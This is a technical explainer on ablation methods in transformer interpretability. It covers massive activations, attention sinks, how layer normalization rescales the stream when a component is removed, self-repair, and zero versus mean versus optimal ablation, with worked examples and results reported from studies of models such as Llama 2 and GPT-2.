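Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found units near the second extreme in Llama 2 7B. In a few units of an early MLP block, w_gate and w_up point in almost the same direction, and on certain tokens SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged. The output is then close to the square of a single number, so it always has the same sign and grows very quickly as that number gets larger in magnitude. Very large output weights amplify it further. These units write constants thousands of times larger than a typical entry of the residual stream.

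### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these constants in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They call an entry of the residual stream a massive activation if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, a text has at most four massive activations, because they occur in only two of the stream's dimensions (1415 and 2533) and at no more than two positions, the first token and the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,600, while the median entry is about 0.2.

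Over 100 texts, the largest activation had a mean of 2,556.8 and a standard deviation of 141.0. In the 13-billion-parameter version of the model, the mean was −1,277.5 and the standard deviation was 14.6. Zero is therefore 18 standard deviations from the mean in the smaller model and 88 in the larger one. At a position of median size in the smaller model, the mean was 0.2 and the standard deviation was 0.3, so zero is an ordinary value there.

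Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations with zero, or with their mean values over 100 texts, only at the layer where they first appear, then ran the rest of the model as usual. The table gives perplexity (e raised to the average loss) on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering tests, where guessing would score about 40%.

| | Llama 2 7B: perplexity | Llama 2 7B: accuracy | Llama 2 13B: perplexity | Llama 2 13B: accuracy |
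|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of median-sized entries did no harm.

This experiment cleanly separates μ from δ(x). Setting the activations to zero and setting them to their mean both change the same numbers at the same layer, and both delete whatever those numbers carried about the text. Setting them to the mean barely increases the loss, so δ(x) matters little here, and almost all of the loss increase from zeroing comes from removing the constant μ. Someone who ran only the zero condition would have correctly found that four numbers out of tens of thousands are indispensable, but might have wrongly concluded that they hold essential information about the text.

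The result depends on which token positions the mean covers. Sun and colleagues averaged over the positions where massive activations occur, but many ablation scripts average over all positions. If dimension 1415 is about 2,557 at the first token and near zero at the other 4,095, the average over all positions is about 0.6, so mean ablation at the first token would be nearly the same as zeroing it.

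### Attention sinks

Setting four activations to zero can disable a model because every later attention layer uses them. In Llama 2 7B, massive activations appear in the output of layer 2, and from layer 3 onwards the heads concentrate their attention on the tokens that carry them. These tokens are attention sinks, which receive a large share of many heads' attention regardless of what they mean.

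The process starts at the first token, which can attend only to itself, so the early layers handle it the same way whatever text follows. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, 99.65% of the tokens in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary produced massive activations when they came first. Full stops and line breaks reach the same state because they attend mostly to themselves in some early heads.

Normalization then removes nearly everything that distinguishes one such token from another. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 numbers per position. If two of them are 2,557 and −1,507, RMSNorm divides every entry by about 46. Before the learned gains, the two large entries become 55 and −32, and an ordinary entry of 0.2 becomes 0.004. The next layer therefore receives almost the same vector whatever the word was. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found similar stability in Qwen3-4B,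 which adds no special token at the start of a text. Once the massive activation had appeared, the first token's vector kept nearly the same direction across layers and across inputs from different tasks.

A constant input gives a constant key k_s and a constant value v_s, where s is the sink's position. Heads that use the sink have learned queries that match this key well. Their output at position i is

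r_i = α_is v_s + Σ_(j≠s) α_ij v_j

with α_is often close to one. Sun and colleagues plotted the first term for Llama 2 7B and found it nearly identical at every position and very similar across texts. It works as a bias in a model whose attention layers have no bias parameters.

Suppose a head's score is 5 for the sink and 0 for each of three other tokens. The sink receives 98% of the attention and the others share 2%. If the sink's score drops to 0, each of the four tokens receives 25%, and the share of the head's output that comes from the other three rises from 2% to 75%. Zeroing the massive activations plausibly has this effect on many heads in every later layer, and it also collapses the normalization scale at the sink.

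Sinks are therefore a third source of mean offsets, and they give heads nonzero means even in bias-free models. The size of these offsets depends on v_s. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes another account of sinks, in which they absorb surplus attention without contributing to the output. To the extent that this account holds for a head, v_s is small and the sink adds little to the head's offset.

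Studies that zero heads are harder to interpret because zeroing may also remove a constant the model relies on. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, zeroed groups of about 5 to 10 heads in reasoning models. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, zeroing heads they had identified on trivia questions reduced the score on all four reasoning benchmarks to 0, including one where the intact model scored 66.2%. In a 7-billion-parameter model, zeroing the corresponding group did far less harm, and the score on one mathematics benchmark rose from 40.0% to 50.0%. The small model may depend on what those heads compute or on a constant they supply, and zero ablation alone can't distinguish the two.

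### Do models need massive activations?

If massive activations stand in for a missing bias, a model that has such a bias should not develop them. Sun and colleagues tested this by training three versions of GPT-2. One had an extra learned key k′ and value v′ in every head, which gave each head something constant to attend to. All three performed equally well, and only the version with the extra keys and values did not develop massive activations.

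Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, reproduced the disappearance in GPT-2, though their version scored worse on a test of common-sense reasoning. In a Llama-style model with 1 billion parameters, the extra keys and values did not remove the massive activations. The largest activation was 1,512 with them and 1,416 without. The missing-bias explanation is therefore incomplete, at least in this form.

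*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports a wider set of trials on Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters. Normalizing each block's output as well as its input cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but left the sinks about as common as before. Adding a gate that let each head scale its own output based on the current token nearly eliminated both the massive activations and the sinks. Neither change noticeably worsened perplexity. Heads seem to need a way to contribute little when they have nothing useful to add, and massive activations seem to be one of several ways to do this. Zeroing is still no safer in a trained model, because its weights already rely on the method it learned in training.

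### Models that barely react

Owen and colleagues also repeated the zero and mean replacements on a much wider range of models. The table gives some of their results for Wikipedia text. The last column gives the change in perplexity as ablation loss, in nats.

| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to mean | Ablation loss from zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 | 15.5 |
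| OLMo-7B-0724 | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 | 7.7 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 | 6.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 | 2.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 | 2.3 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 | 0.07 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 | 0.005 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 | 0.005 |

For Llama 2 7B, they measured a perplexity of 8,977 after zeroing, so the infinite value from 2024 was probably a numerical overflow.

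The "set to mean" column is weaker evidence than it looks, because every text in these runs began with the same special start token. The first token attends only to itself, so its activations were identical on every input, and replacing them with their mean could not change anything. The runs without a start token are more informative because the first token varies. LLaMA-3.2-1B went from 9.07 to 7,365 when the activations were set to zero and to 9.09 when they were set to the mean, which confirms the main result. Gemma-3-12B went from 14.35 to 15.87 with zero and to 14.91 with the mean, so in that model the variation around the mean also had a small effect.

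The models at the bottom of the table all have massive activations by the same definition, yet zeroing those activations does little harm. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator that separates these models from the others. They did notice a weak tendency for the damage to be worst where massive activations appear abruptly in an early layer, stay constant and vanish abruptly near the end. In Falcon-2-11B, the largest activation rises in several steps through the middle layers. A plausible explanation is that later layers write most of the constant again after it is zeroed at the layer where it first appears. Zeroing it at every layer would test this. Gemma-7B is an exception to the pattern, with a perplexity above 10²⁴ after zeroing even though its activations peak in the last layer.

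In Gemma-2-9B, zeroing the massive activations raises perplexity only from 6.38 to 7.09, but leaving out the start token raises it to 122.6, so the model relies on that token. Everything the model computes at the start token is constant, including the thousands of entries of ordinary size that the experiment did not zero. The useful part of the constant may be spread over many of those entries.

The question is still open, but work from 2026 found that extra normalization after each block, which Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 use, limits massive activations without removing sinks. That fits the mild results for Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-12B, but not the result for Gemma-2-2B in the table or for Gemma-3-4B, where zeroing raised perplexity from 6.88 to 172.

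Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* that some model families, including Pythia and Gemma 3, have massive activations at every token, while others have them at only a few. They propose that a massive activation pushes a neuron's input far from the threshold where the neuron switches on or off, so small changes to the text are less likely to flip it. In a small GPT trained on Shakespeare, zeroing the four largest activations lowered accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0% and nearly quadrupled the number of thresholds close to the data. Zeroing four random activations changed neither much. In Pythia-160M, zeroing the six largest lowered accuracy from 41.2% to 21.1%.

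This is another way for a constant to act as a bias, without involving attention. But the comparison was between large activations and random ones, with no mean-ablation condition, so it can't separate the loss of the constant from the loss of information. The loss of information could matter more when every token has its own massive activations.

### Replacing pruned units with their mean

Researchers who prune networks have long had a way to keep the constant. Suppose an MLP block computes Σ_u n_u w_u + b_out and an engineer wants to remove a set P of its neurons. Replacing each removed neuron with its mean μ_u leaves a fixed vector, which can go into the bias:

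b_out(new) = b_out + Σ_(u in P) μ_u w_u

If an engineer removes neurons and adds their mean contributions to the output bias, the pruned block is as small as if the engineer had zeroed them (plus one bias vector if it had none before). For example, if two removed neurons have means of 5 and 2 and output weights of 0.4 and −1, the bias changes by 5 × 0.4 − 2 × 1 = 0.

*Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) started with the case of a unit that always outputs the same nonzero number. Such a unit carries no information, but deleting it would change the next layer's input. The paper's remedy, mean replacement, replaces a unit's output with its mean. This was expected to change the loss less than zeroing, even for units whose output varies.

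A short calculation gives the conditions under which the mean is the best constant. Let a_s be the unit's activation on input s, and let g_s be the slope of the loss with respect to it. Assume that the curvature k of the loss is the same on all N inputs. Replacing the activation with a constant c then changes the average loss by about

(1/N) Σ_s [ g_s (c − a_s) + ½ k (c − a_s)² ]

If the slopes average zero, the first part doesn't depend on c, and for positive k the second part is smallest at c = μ. Choosing c = 0 instead makes it larger by ½ k μ². *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that the mean is optimal under conditions like these and notes that they hold approximately in well-trained networks, where the slopes are small. But the calculation is reliable only for small changes. When the mean is far from some of the activations, a different constant may do better, and Li and Janson's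 optimal ablation searches for it directly.

The calculation can also help choose which units to prune. If each slope is near zero, the increase in loss from replacing a unit with its mean is proportional to the unit's variance. A unit with a large mean and little variation can therefore be replaced with little increase in loss, even though the size of its activations might make it look like one of the most important in the layer. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) removes low-variance neurons for this reason and moves their means into the next layer's bias.

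*Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration* (2026) applies the same compensation to language models. It estimates the means on text from several domains, since a mean from one kind of text may be wrong for another. It also re-estimates them as pruning proceeds, because removing units in one layer changes the activations in later layers.

The remaining units can sometimes replace part of δ(x), which a constant can't do. If a removed neuron usually rises and falls with one that stays, a larger weight on the remaining neuron recovers some of the lost variation. *COEC* (2026) computes new weights for the remaining channels so that the layer's output stays close to the original on sample texts. This compensates for more of the loss than mean ablation does, but it is unsuitable for interpretability because the new weights would hide the loss of information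 that the researcher set out to measure.

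## Layer normalization: how zeroing one component rescales the others

Zeroing a transformer component changes the normalization scale S, which depends on the whole residual stream. In most models, this rescales everything else that later blocks read, even if the component has no mean offset.

The residual stream is h = r + A, where A is one head's output and r is everything else. The next block receives (r + A)/S in the intact model and r/S′ after zeroing, where S and S′ are the normalization scales before and after zeroing. If S′ is 2% smaller than S, every remaining term reaches that block about 2% larger, even though the other components' outputs have not changed.

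### When the scale falls

Under RMSNorm, S² is the squared length of the stream divided by d, and

|r + A|² = |r|² + 2 r·A + |A|²

Zeroing A removes the last two terms. Since |A|² is positive, S falls unless A points strongly against the rest of the stream. Even a head whose output is at right angles to the rest of the stream adds length. In that case, if |r| = 10 and |A| = 2, zeroing the head lowers the squared length from 104 to 100, and S falls by about 2%.

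The other ablations put something back. Split A into its mean offset μ and its deviation δ, and assume that the ablation leaves r unchanged, as it does for a head in the last layer of some models. Let C be the average of r·δ, which is positive when the head's variation tends to line up with the rest of the stream, let V be the average of |δ|², and let r̄ be the average of r. The average squared length then falls by these amounts:

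| Ablation | Fall in average squared length |
|---|---|
| Resample | 2C |
| Mean | 2C + V |
| Zero | 2C + V + \|μ\|² + 2 r̄·μ |

Resampling replaces the head's output with a vector of typical length, so the stream loses only the output's alignment with the rest of the stream. Mean ablation also removes the length contributed by the output's variation around its mean, and zero ablation removes the mean as well. Zero ablation therefore shrinks the stream most, unless the head's mean output points against the average stream.

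### The formula for a last-layer head

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived the effect on the prediction for the simplest case, a last-layer head in a model whose attention and MLP blocks run in parallel. The head's output goes straight to the final normalization and the unembedding because no other block takes it as input.

Let L be the unembedding row for the correct next token, with the normalization's gain folded in. Leaving out constant biases, the token's logit is h·L/S. The head's direct effect, DE, is its own share of that logit, A·L/S. If an ablation changes the head's output by ΔA, then ΔDE = ΔA·L/S, and the new logit is

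logit′ = (h + ΔA)·L / S′ = (S/S′)·(logit + ΔDE)

Subtracting the old logit gives

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE

The ΔDE term is the loss of the head's contribution, slightly magnified. The other term is the rescaling of the whole existing logit, which is usually much larger than any one head's contribution to it.

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.3 of it, and zeroing the head lowers S by 2%. With S′ = 0.98·S, the terms are

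(1/0.98 − 1) × 15 = 0.306

(1/0.98) × (−0.3) = −0.306

and they cancel exactly. The head supported the correct token, but zeroing it leaves that token's logit at 15. This happens whenever the head accounts for the same fraction of the scale as of the logit, here 2%. If S had fallen by 3%, the logit would have risen to 15.15, and the head would have looked harmful.

How much this matters depends on what the researcher measures. Suppose a rival token has a logit of 13 and the head contributes nothing to it. Zeroing the head raises the rival to 13.27, so the correct token's lead shrinks from 2 to 1.73. Without the rescaling, it would have shrunk to 1.7. The rescaling offsets the whole loss in the correct token's logit but only about a tenth of the loss in its lead. This is because it multiplies all logits by the same factor, which adds little to a small gap. Rushing and Nanda subtract the average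 logit before measuring, so their results describe the correct token's lead over an average token. They note that a ratio S/S′ of 1.02 adds 0.2 to a gap of 10 logits, which is not negligible beside direct effects that seldom exceed 4.

### Measurements on Pythia-160M

Rushing and Nanda tested the argument on a last-layer head of Pythia-160M, a small open model with parallel blocks. They ran the model on a million tokens and kept the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. S fell on 100% of these tokens under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resample ablation. This order matches the prediction in the table above.

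The token selection probably raised all three figures. When a head strongly supports the correct token, other components tend to support it too. Their outputs therefore point in similar directions, and removing one shortens the residual stream more than usual.

Zeroing another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head's direct effect was positive. No later block could have compensated, so the whole increase came from the final normalization.

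Zeroing isn't always so disruptive. In an appendix, Rushing and Nanda compare two last-layer heads of GPT-2 Small. Zeroing one head changed the scale far more than the other two ablations did, but all three ablations changed it by similar amounts for the other head. The table suggests an explanation for the second result, since the terms that separate the three ablations are small when a head has a small mean offset and varies little in length. A researcher can check this easily by recording S with and without the ablation.

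### Self-repair

Self-repair is the difference between the change in the logit and the change in the head's direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is ablated and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. Wang and colleagues saw this in GPT-2 in 2023, when backup heads took over from the heads the researchers removed. Rushing and Nanda later found self-repair on ordinary text in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution.

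Rushing and Nanda suggest that normalization may account for about 30% of self-repair, but they treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise estimate. It is the repair due to normalization as a share of the head's direct effect, averaged over the selected tokens after they capped each token's value between 0% and 100%. Without the cap, tokens with tiny direct effects produced extremely large percentages. An average of 30% could mean that normalization repairs about 30% of the effect on every token, or that it repairs all of it on 30% of tokens and none on the rest. They obtained the figure with resample ablation, which usually changes S less than zeroing does.

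*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates normalization from the other causes more carefully. The researchers removed the three heads that do most to supply the right name in GPT-2 Small's name-picking task. The right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The researchers then repeated the ablated runs using the values of S from the intact model. The backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance, but the average growth of the other heads dropped below zero. Rescaling therefore isn't the main reason the backups respond, but it can make unrelated heads look like backups.

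Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, zeroed name-retrieving heads in GPT-2 XL and split the repair into exact parts. With ten heads zeroed, the model recovered 0.97 logits of the right name's lead:

| Source of the repair | Logits |
|---|---|
| Copy-suppression heads, which normally hold down the name the model is about to predict, suppressing it less | 0.32 |
| All other heads and MLP blocks | 0.51 |
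| Final normalization | 0.14 |

Normalization accounts for about 14% here. The share is plausibly lower than 30% because the outcome was the difference between two names' logits rather than a single logit. Gupta and colleagues also folded the value biases into the layers when they loaded the model, so zeroing a head left its bias constant in the stream. The normalization term never exceeded 0.21 logits, and it turned slightly negative when they zeroed more than about 140 heads. The correct name still had the higher logit on average then, which suggests that the altered stream had become longer than the original. Removing many heads changes the output of later blocks, so the scale doesn't have to keep falling.

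The same study found less self-repair in larger models. When zeroing removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model recovered about 0.55, slightly more than it lost, while the 12-billion-parameter model recovered only about 0.12. At least on this task, a small ablation loss is therefore weaker evidence that a head is unimportant in a small model than in a large one.

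Much of the apparent compensation after an ablation may already be present before it. Rushing and Nanda describe neurons that partly cancel an earlier component: if a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3x. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found the same pattern in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. They gradually weakened the signal from one or two important neurons and measured the contributions of 81 later units. The contributions of 68 changed roughly linearly with the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. Their opposition weakens as the signal does, without any unit having to switch on.

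In that study, normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response in the units checked. But the researchers replaced each important neuron's activation with its value on the opposite statement, which does not necessarily shorten the stream. Ahmad and colleagues say their result does not carry over to deletion, where they would still hold S fixed as a control.

### Heads in earlier layers

When a researcher zeroes a head in an earlier layer, the change in scale also affects every later block. Queries and keys both come from normalized streams, so if S falls by 2% at both positions and the layer has no query or key biases, the attention score is multiplied by 1/0.98², or about 1.04. A gap of 5 between two scores becomes 5.2, and the odds in favour of the higher-scoring token rise from about 148 to 1 to about 182 to 1.

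In an MLP block, the weighted input to each neuron grows by 2% while its bias stays the same, so neurons close to their thresholds can switch on or off. The block's output then changes, which changes S again for later blocks. No simple formula gives the total effect, which differs between positions. At tokens with massive activations, which dominate S, zeroing an ordinary head hardly changes the scale.

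### LayerNorm, RMSNorm and the position of the normalization

The formula holds for both kinds of normalization, but under LayerNorm a component that adds the same number to every entry has no effect on S. Suppose a head writes (2, 2, 2, 2) and the rest of the stream is (3, 1, −1, −3), for a total of (5, 3, 1, −1). Under LayerNorm, S is √5 with or without the head. Under RMSNorm, zeroing the head lowers S from 3 to √5, about 2.24, so the normalized contribution from the rest of the stream grows by 34%.

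The place of the normalization matters more. Writing f for an attention or MLP block, the main arrangements are:

| Arrangement | Update to the stream | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | h + f(Norm(h)) | GPT-2 |
| Input and output | h + Norm(f(Norm(h))) | Gemma 2 |
| Output only | h + Norm(f(h)) | OLMo 2 |
| Original post-norm | Norm(h + f(h)) | the first transformers |

*Peri-LN* (2025) and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* group OLMo 2 with Gemma 2. *LayerRoPE* (2026) separates them because OLMo 2 normalizes only the output each block adds to the residual stream.

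Normalizing a block's output creates a new problem for single-head ablation, because zeroing one head rescales the others. Suppose an attention layer has two heads that write vectors of lengths 3 and 4 at right angles, so their sum has length 5. The output normalization rescales this sum to a standard length. If a researcher zeroes the shorter head, the normalization rescales the remaining vector from length 4 to the same standard length, which makes that head's contribution 25% larger than before. Two heads make this an extreme case, but in any such layer the normalization enlarges the remaining heads' contributions, partly offsetting the lost length before any later layer reads the output. Zeroing the whole block after its output normalization avoids this.

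In the output-only arrangement, a block reads the stream without dividing it by S, so removing an earlier component doesn't rescale the other terms in the block's input. In the original post-norm arrangement, the model divides the stream itself after every addition, so zeroing a block enlarges what earlier layers wrote, and the model carries the enlarged version forward.

### Freezing the scale

The usual remedy is to freeze S. The researcher runs the intact model, records S at every normalization and token position, and uses those values in the ablated run. In the worked example, the logit would then fall by exactly 0.3. Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing S or avoiding zero ablation.

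Freezing S changes what the ablation measures, because some components affect the output through S. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, studied "confidence neurons" in the last MLP block of GPT-2 Medium. These neurons have large output weights but affect all logits about equally, so they barely favour one token over another. They can still make the residual stream vector longer, which shrinks the gaps between logits and makes the prediction less certain.

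Suppose the rest of the stream has length 12 and such a neuron adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to it, for a total length of 13. Zeroing the neuron raises a lead of 4 logits to 4 × 13/12 = 4.33. With S frozen, the lead stays at 4, and a researcher would conclude that the neuron is useless. When Baroni and colleagues mean-ablated three of these neurons, the loss rose, but the same ablations had no effect in a version of the model without LayerNorm.

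They also measured how far the two approaches differ for attention heads. For each head in GPT-2 Small, they subtracted its output from the final stream, recomputed S in the last LayerNorm, and compared the result with the frozen-scale estimate. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average size of the true effect (confidence interval 30% to 66%). This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of normalization in a zero ablation, because it changes no other component. A frozen-scale result is a sensible measure of what a head writes toward a token, but a poor estimate of how removing the head changes the logit.

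### Models without LayerNorm

Another way to avoid the problem is to study a model that doesn't divide by S. Heimersheim (2024) removed this division from GPT-2 Small in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, and Baroni and colleagues did the same for all four GPT-2 sizes. They worked on one normalization at a time, replacing S with a constant equal to its average over many tokens and then briefly training the model. Replacing them all at once ruined the model. In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) instead gradually removed all the normalizations together.

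The table gives the loss on web text after fine-tuning, with LayerNorm intact or fully removed.

| GPT-2 size | With LayerNorm | Removed one at a time | Faded out together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.531 |

Removing layer normalization raises the loss only slightly. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a similar result for a different architecture, a GPT-2-sized model with an altered softmax, where removing all 25 normalizations raised the loss by 0.009.

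In these models the discrepancy that Baroni and colleagues measured is exactly zero, so subtracting a head from the final stream removes only its direct effect. Small models trained without normalization from the start may also be easier to analyse. In *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026), ablations separated the roles of attention and MLP blocks more clearly in such models than in versions with RMSNorm, although overall patterns were similar.

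But a model without LayerNorm behaves differently from the original. Baroni and colleagues found that their models without LayerNorm were overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions (a measure of uncertainty) fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The first token's vector, which grows to a length of about 3,600 in the original, stayed between about 300 and 500. GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm also failed badly on a few unusual texts, which raised its average loss on one dataset to 130 while the median stayed near 1.

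Kanavalau and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the final normalization. Once the correct token has the highest logit, a model without this normalization can lower its loss by making the last vector longer, which enlarges every logit. They had to add a penalty to keep that length near a fixed target.

Removing LayerNorm also doesn't stop zeroing from deleting the mean offset. Baroni and colleagues found that removing it didn't make attribution patching more accurate either. This method uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation, and researchers had blamed LayerNorm for its errors. The result suggests that other nonlinear steps were probably responsible.

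## Deleting information versus inserting a false signal

Losing a constant or changing the normalization scale can worsen a model's predictions without removing any information about the input. Li and Janson call an ablation's effect deletion when later layers lose information about the input that they would have used, and spoofing when the replacement value gives them wrong information. How much spoofing zero ablation causes depends on how later layers respond to a zero.

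### Two kinds of spoofing

Spoofing can make the model treat one input as if it were another. Suppose a neuron outputs 6 when the text contains a question and 0 when it doesn't. If a researcher zeroes the neuron on a text with a question, later layers receive the usual signal for "no question". Zero is a normal value for this neuron, so a check for unusual activations would not detect the false signal.

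Spoofing can also make the model process an input in a way it never did in training. Suppose a neuron always outputs 4 or 6, and a later neuron computes ReLU(3 − a), where a is the first neuron's activation. The later neuron outputs 0 on every input, because 3 − a is always negative. Setting the first neuron to 0 makes the later one output 3, whereas setting it to any constant of 3 or more would have kept the later one at 0. A ReLU neuron receives no gradient when its input is negative, so the loss never shaped what the later neuron now adds to the residual stream.

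When Li and Janson describe inserting a false signal, they mainly mean one that conflicts with information from the rest of the model. If the remaining components encode that a text is in French and the replacement value encodes that it is in English, later activations may take values that never occurred during training.

Fixing A at any constant c deletes the same information, because the output M(x; do(A = c)) can then depend on x only through the other components. If setting A to zero gives an ablation loss of 0.8 and another constant gives 0.1, the missing information can't explain the difference, because both ablated models lack it.

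The question-detecting neuron shows how large the difference can be. Suppose half of the texts contain a question, and nothing else in the model affects the prediction that the next token is "Yes". The model gives "Yes" a probability of sigmoid(a − 3), which is 95% with a question and 5% without. The ablation loss is the KL divergence from the intact model's probabilities, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

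Replacing the activation with 3 makes the model predict a probability of 50% every time, which raises the loss by 0.50 nats. No predictor without access to the neuron could do better, so this increase comes from deleting the information. Replacing the activation with zero raises the loss by 1.36 nats. The additional 0.86 nats arise because zero falsely signals "no question" on half of the texts.

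Resampling also gives a loss of 1.36, because the random draw is wrong half of the time. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that zeroing can have effects unrelated to a component's role, and describes resampling as a way to avoid off-distribution activations. But a resampled value can be typical and still be false for the current text. Li and Janson give an extreme example in which a classifier makes opposite predictions on two inputs with complete certainty. Without the relevant component, a sensible model would give each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of log 2, or 0.69 nats. Swapping in the activation from the other input makes the loss infinite, because the ablated model gives the right answer a probability of zero.

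### The black-image baseline

The same problem arises in research on image classifiers. Many attribution methods, which score pixels, need a baseline to represent missing pixels. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) examines several baselines and the assumptions behind each.

Integrated gradients, one of the best-known methods, follows a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual image x and sets

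attribution of pixel i = (x_i − x′_i) × (average slope of the output with respect to pixel i along the line)

With a black baseline (x′_i = 0), integrated gradients gives a black pixel an attribution of exactly zero, however much the prediction depends on that pixel being black. For example, suppose a classifier's score for "crow" includes the term −4x_i, where x_i is the pixel's brightness from 0 to 1. A black pixel adds 2 to the score compared with a mid-grey baseline of 0.5, but nothing compared with a black one. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) finds that integrated gradients underestimates the importance of darker pixels. It instead draws the reference points from the neighbourhood of the input image.

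A black patch can also add content. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied the bias that blacking out pixels introduces. In one example, reproduced in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), they removed various regions of a flatworm photograph. Whichever regions they removed, ResNet-50, a convolutional network, gave a wrong label such as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling". "Crossword puzzle" is an understandable label for a picture covered in a grid of blank squares. This is the first kind of spoofing, since the network treats the image as a picture of something else.

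Jain and colleagues argue that transformers allow a more natural way to remove parts of an image. A vision transformer takes the image as a set of patches, and attention can average over any number of them, so the model can run with some patches left out. When patches were left out, the model kept its original label or gave a reasonable one. A component's term in the residual stream can't be removed this way, because omitting it is the same as setting it to zero.

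Unlike a black pixel, which is always image content, a zero activation isn't always a false signal. If later layers respond to a neuron's zero exactly as they would to having no information from that neuron, zeroing it only deletes information.

### The lowest loss a constant can reach

Li and Janson use optimal ablation to answer the question of how well the model could have done without the component. Write

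g(a) = E[ L(M(X; do(A = a)), M(X)) ]

for the average loss when the replacement is a, and let a\* be the value that makes g smallest. Their theorem states that no total ablation method has a lower loss than g(a\*). The proof is short.

1. Let R be the replacement, either a constant or a random value independent of the input X.
2. Hold R at some value a and average over inputs. Because R is independent of X, the inputs have the same distribution whatever a is, so the average is g(a).
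3. By the definition of a\*, g(a) is at least g(a\*) for every a.
4. Averaging over R therefore gives E[g(R)] ≥ g(a\*).

The theorem covers zero, mean and resample ablation, but not counterfactual ablation, whose replacement depends on the input.

This follows mathematically just because an average can't be lower than the minimum. Li and Janson's substantive claim is their interpretation of the excess loss, g(0) − g(a\*) for zero ablation, which they attribute entirely to spoofing.

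One case has an exact solution. Suppose the model's output is WA(x) + r(x), where r(x) is everything that the other components contribute, and the loss is the squared distance from the intact output. If a researcher replaces A(x) with c, r(x) cancels. Splitting the activation into its mean offset μ and its variation δ(x) then gives

E|Wc − WA(X)|² = |W(c − μ)|² + E|Wδ(X)|²

The cross term vanishes because δ averages zero. The second term is the same for every c, so it is the effect of deleting the information. The first term is avoidable because it is zero at c = μ. Under zero ablation it equals |Wμ|², so zero does as well as the mean only if Wμ = 0. This happens when the component has no mean offset or when an offset in that direction has no effect on later layers.

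If W = 2 and the activation is 4 half the time and 6 the other half, mean ablation has a loss of 4 and zero ablation has a loss of 104. Li and Janson note that the mean is still the best constant when W varies with the input, as long as W is independent of the component's activation.

The mean can also be a poor replacement value in a nonlinear model. Suppose a component outputs −1 or 1 equally often and later layers use only its absolute value. The mean output is 0, so mean ablation changes the absolute value from 1 to 0, whereas replacing every output with 1 would leave it unchanged.

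### Measurements on GPT-2 small

Li and Janson compared the methods on indirect object identification, the name-picking task that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small. A typical prompt is "When Anna and Tom left the office, Anna gave the keys to", which the model should continue with "Tom". They ablated each of the 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks separately and measured the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. For counterfactual ablation, they changed only the names in the prompt.

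| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ablation loss | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0035 | 0.0296 |
| Optimal ablation loss as a share of this loss, for the median component | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 100% | 88.9% |
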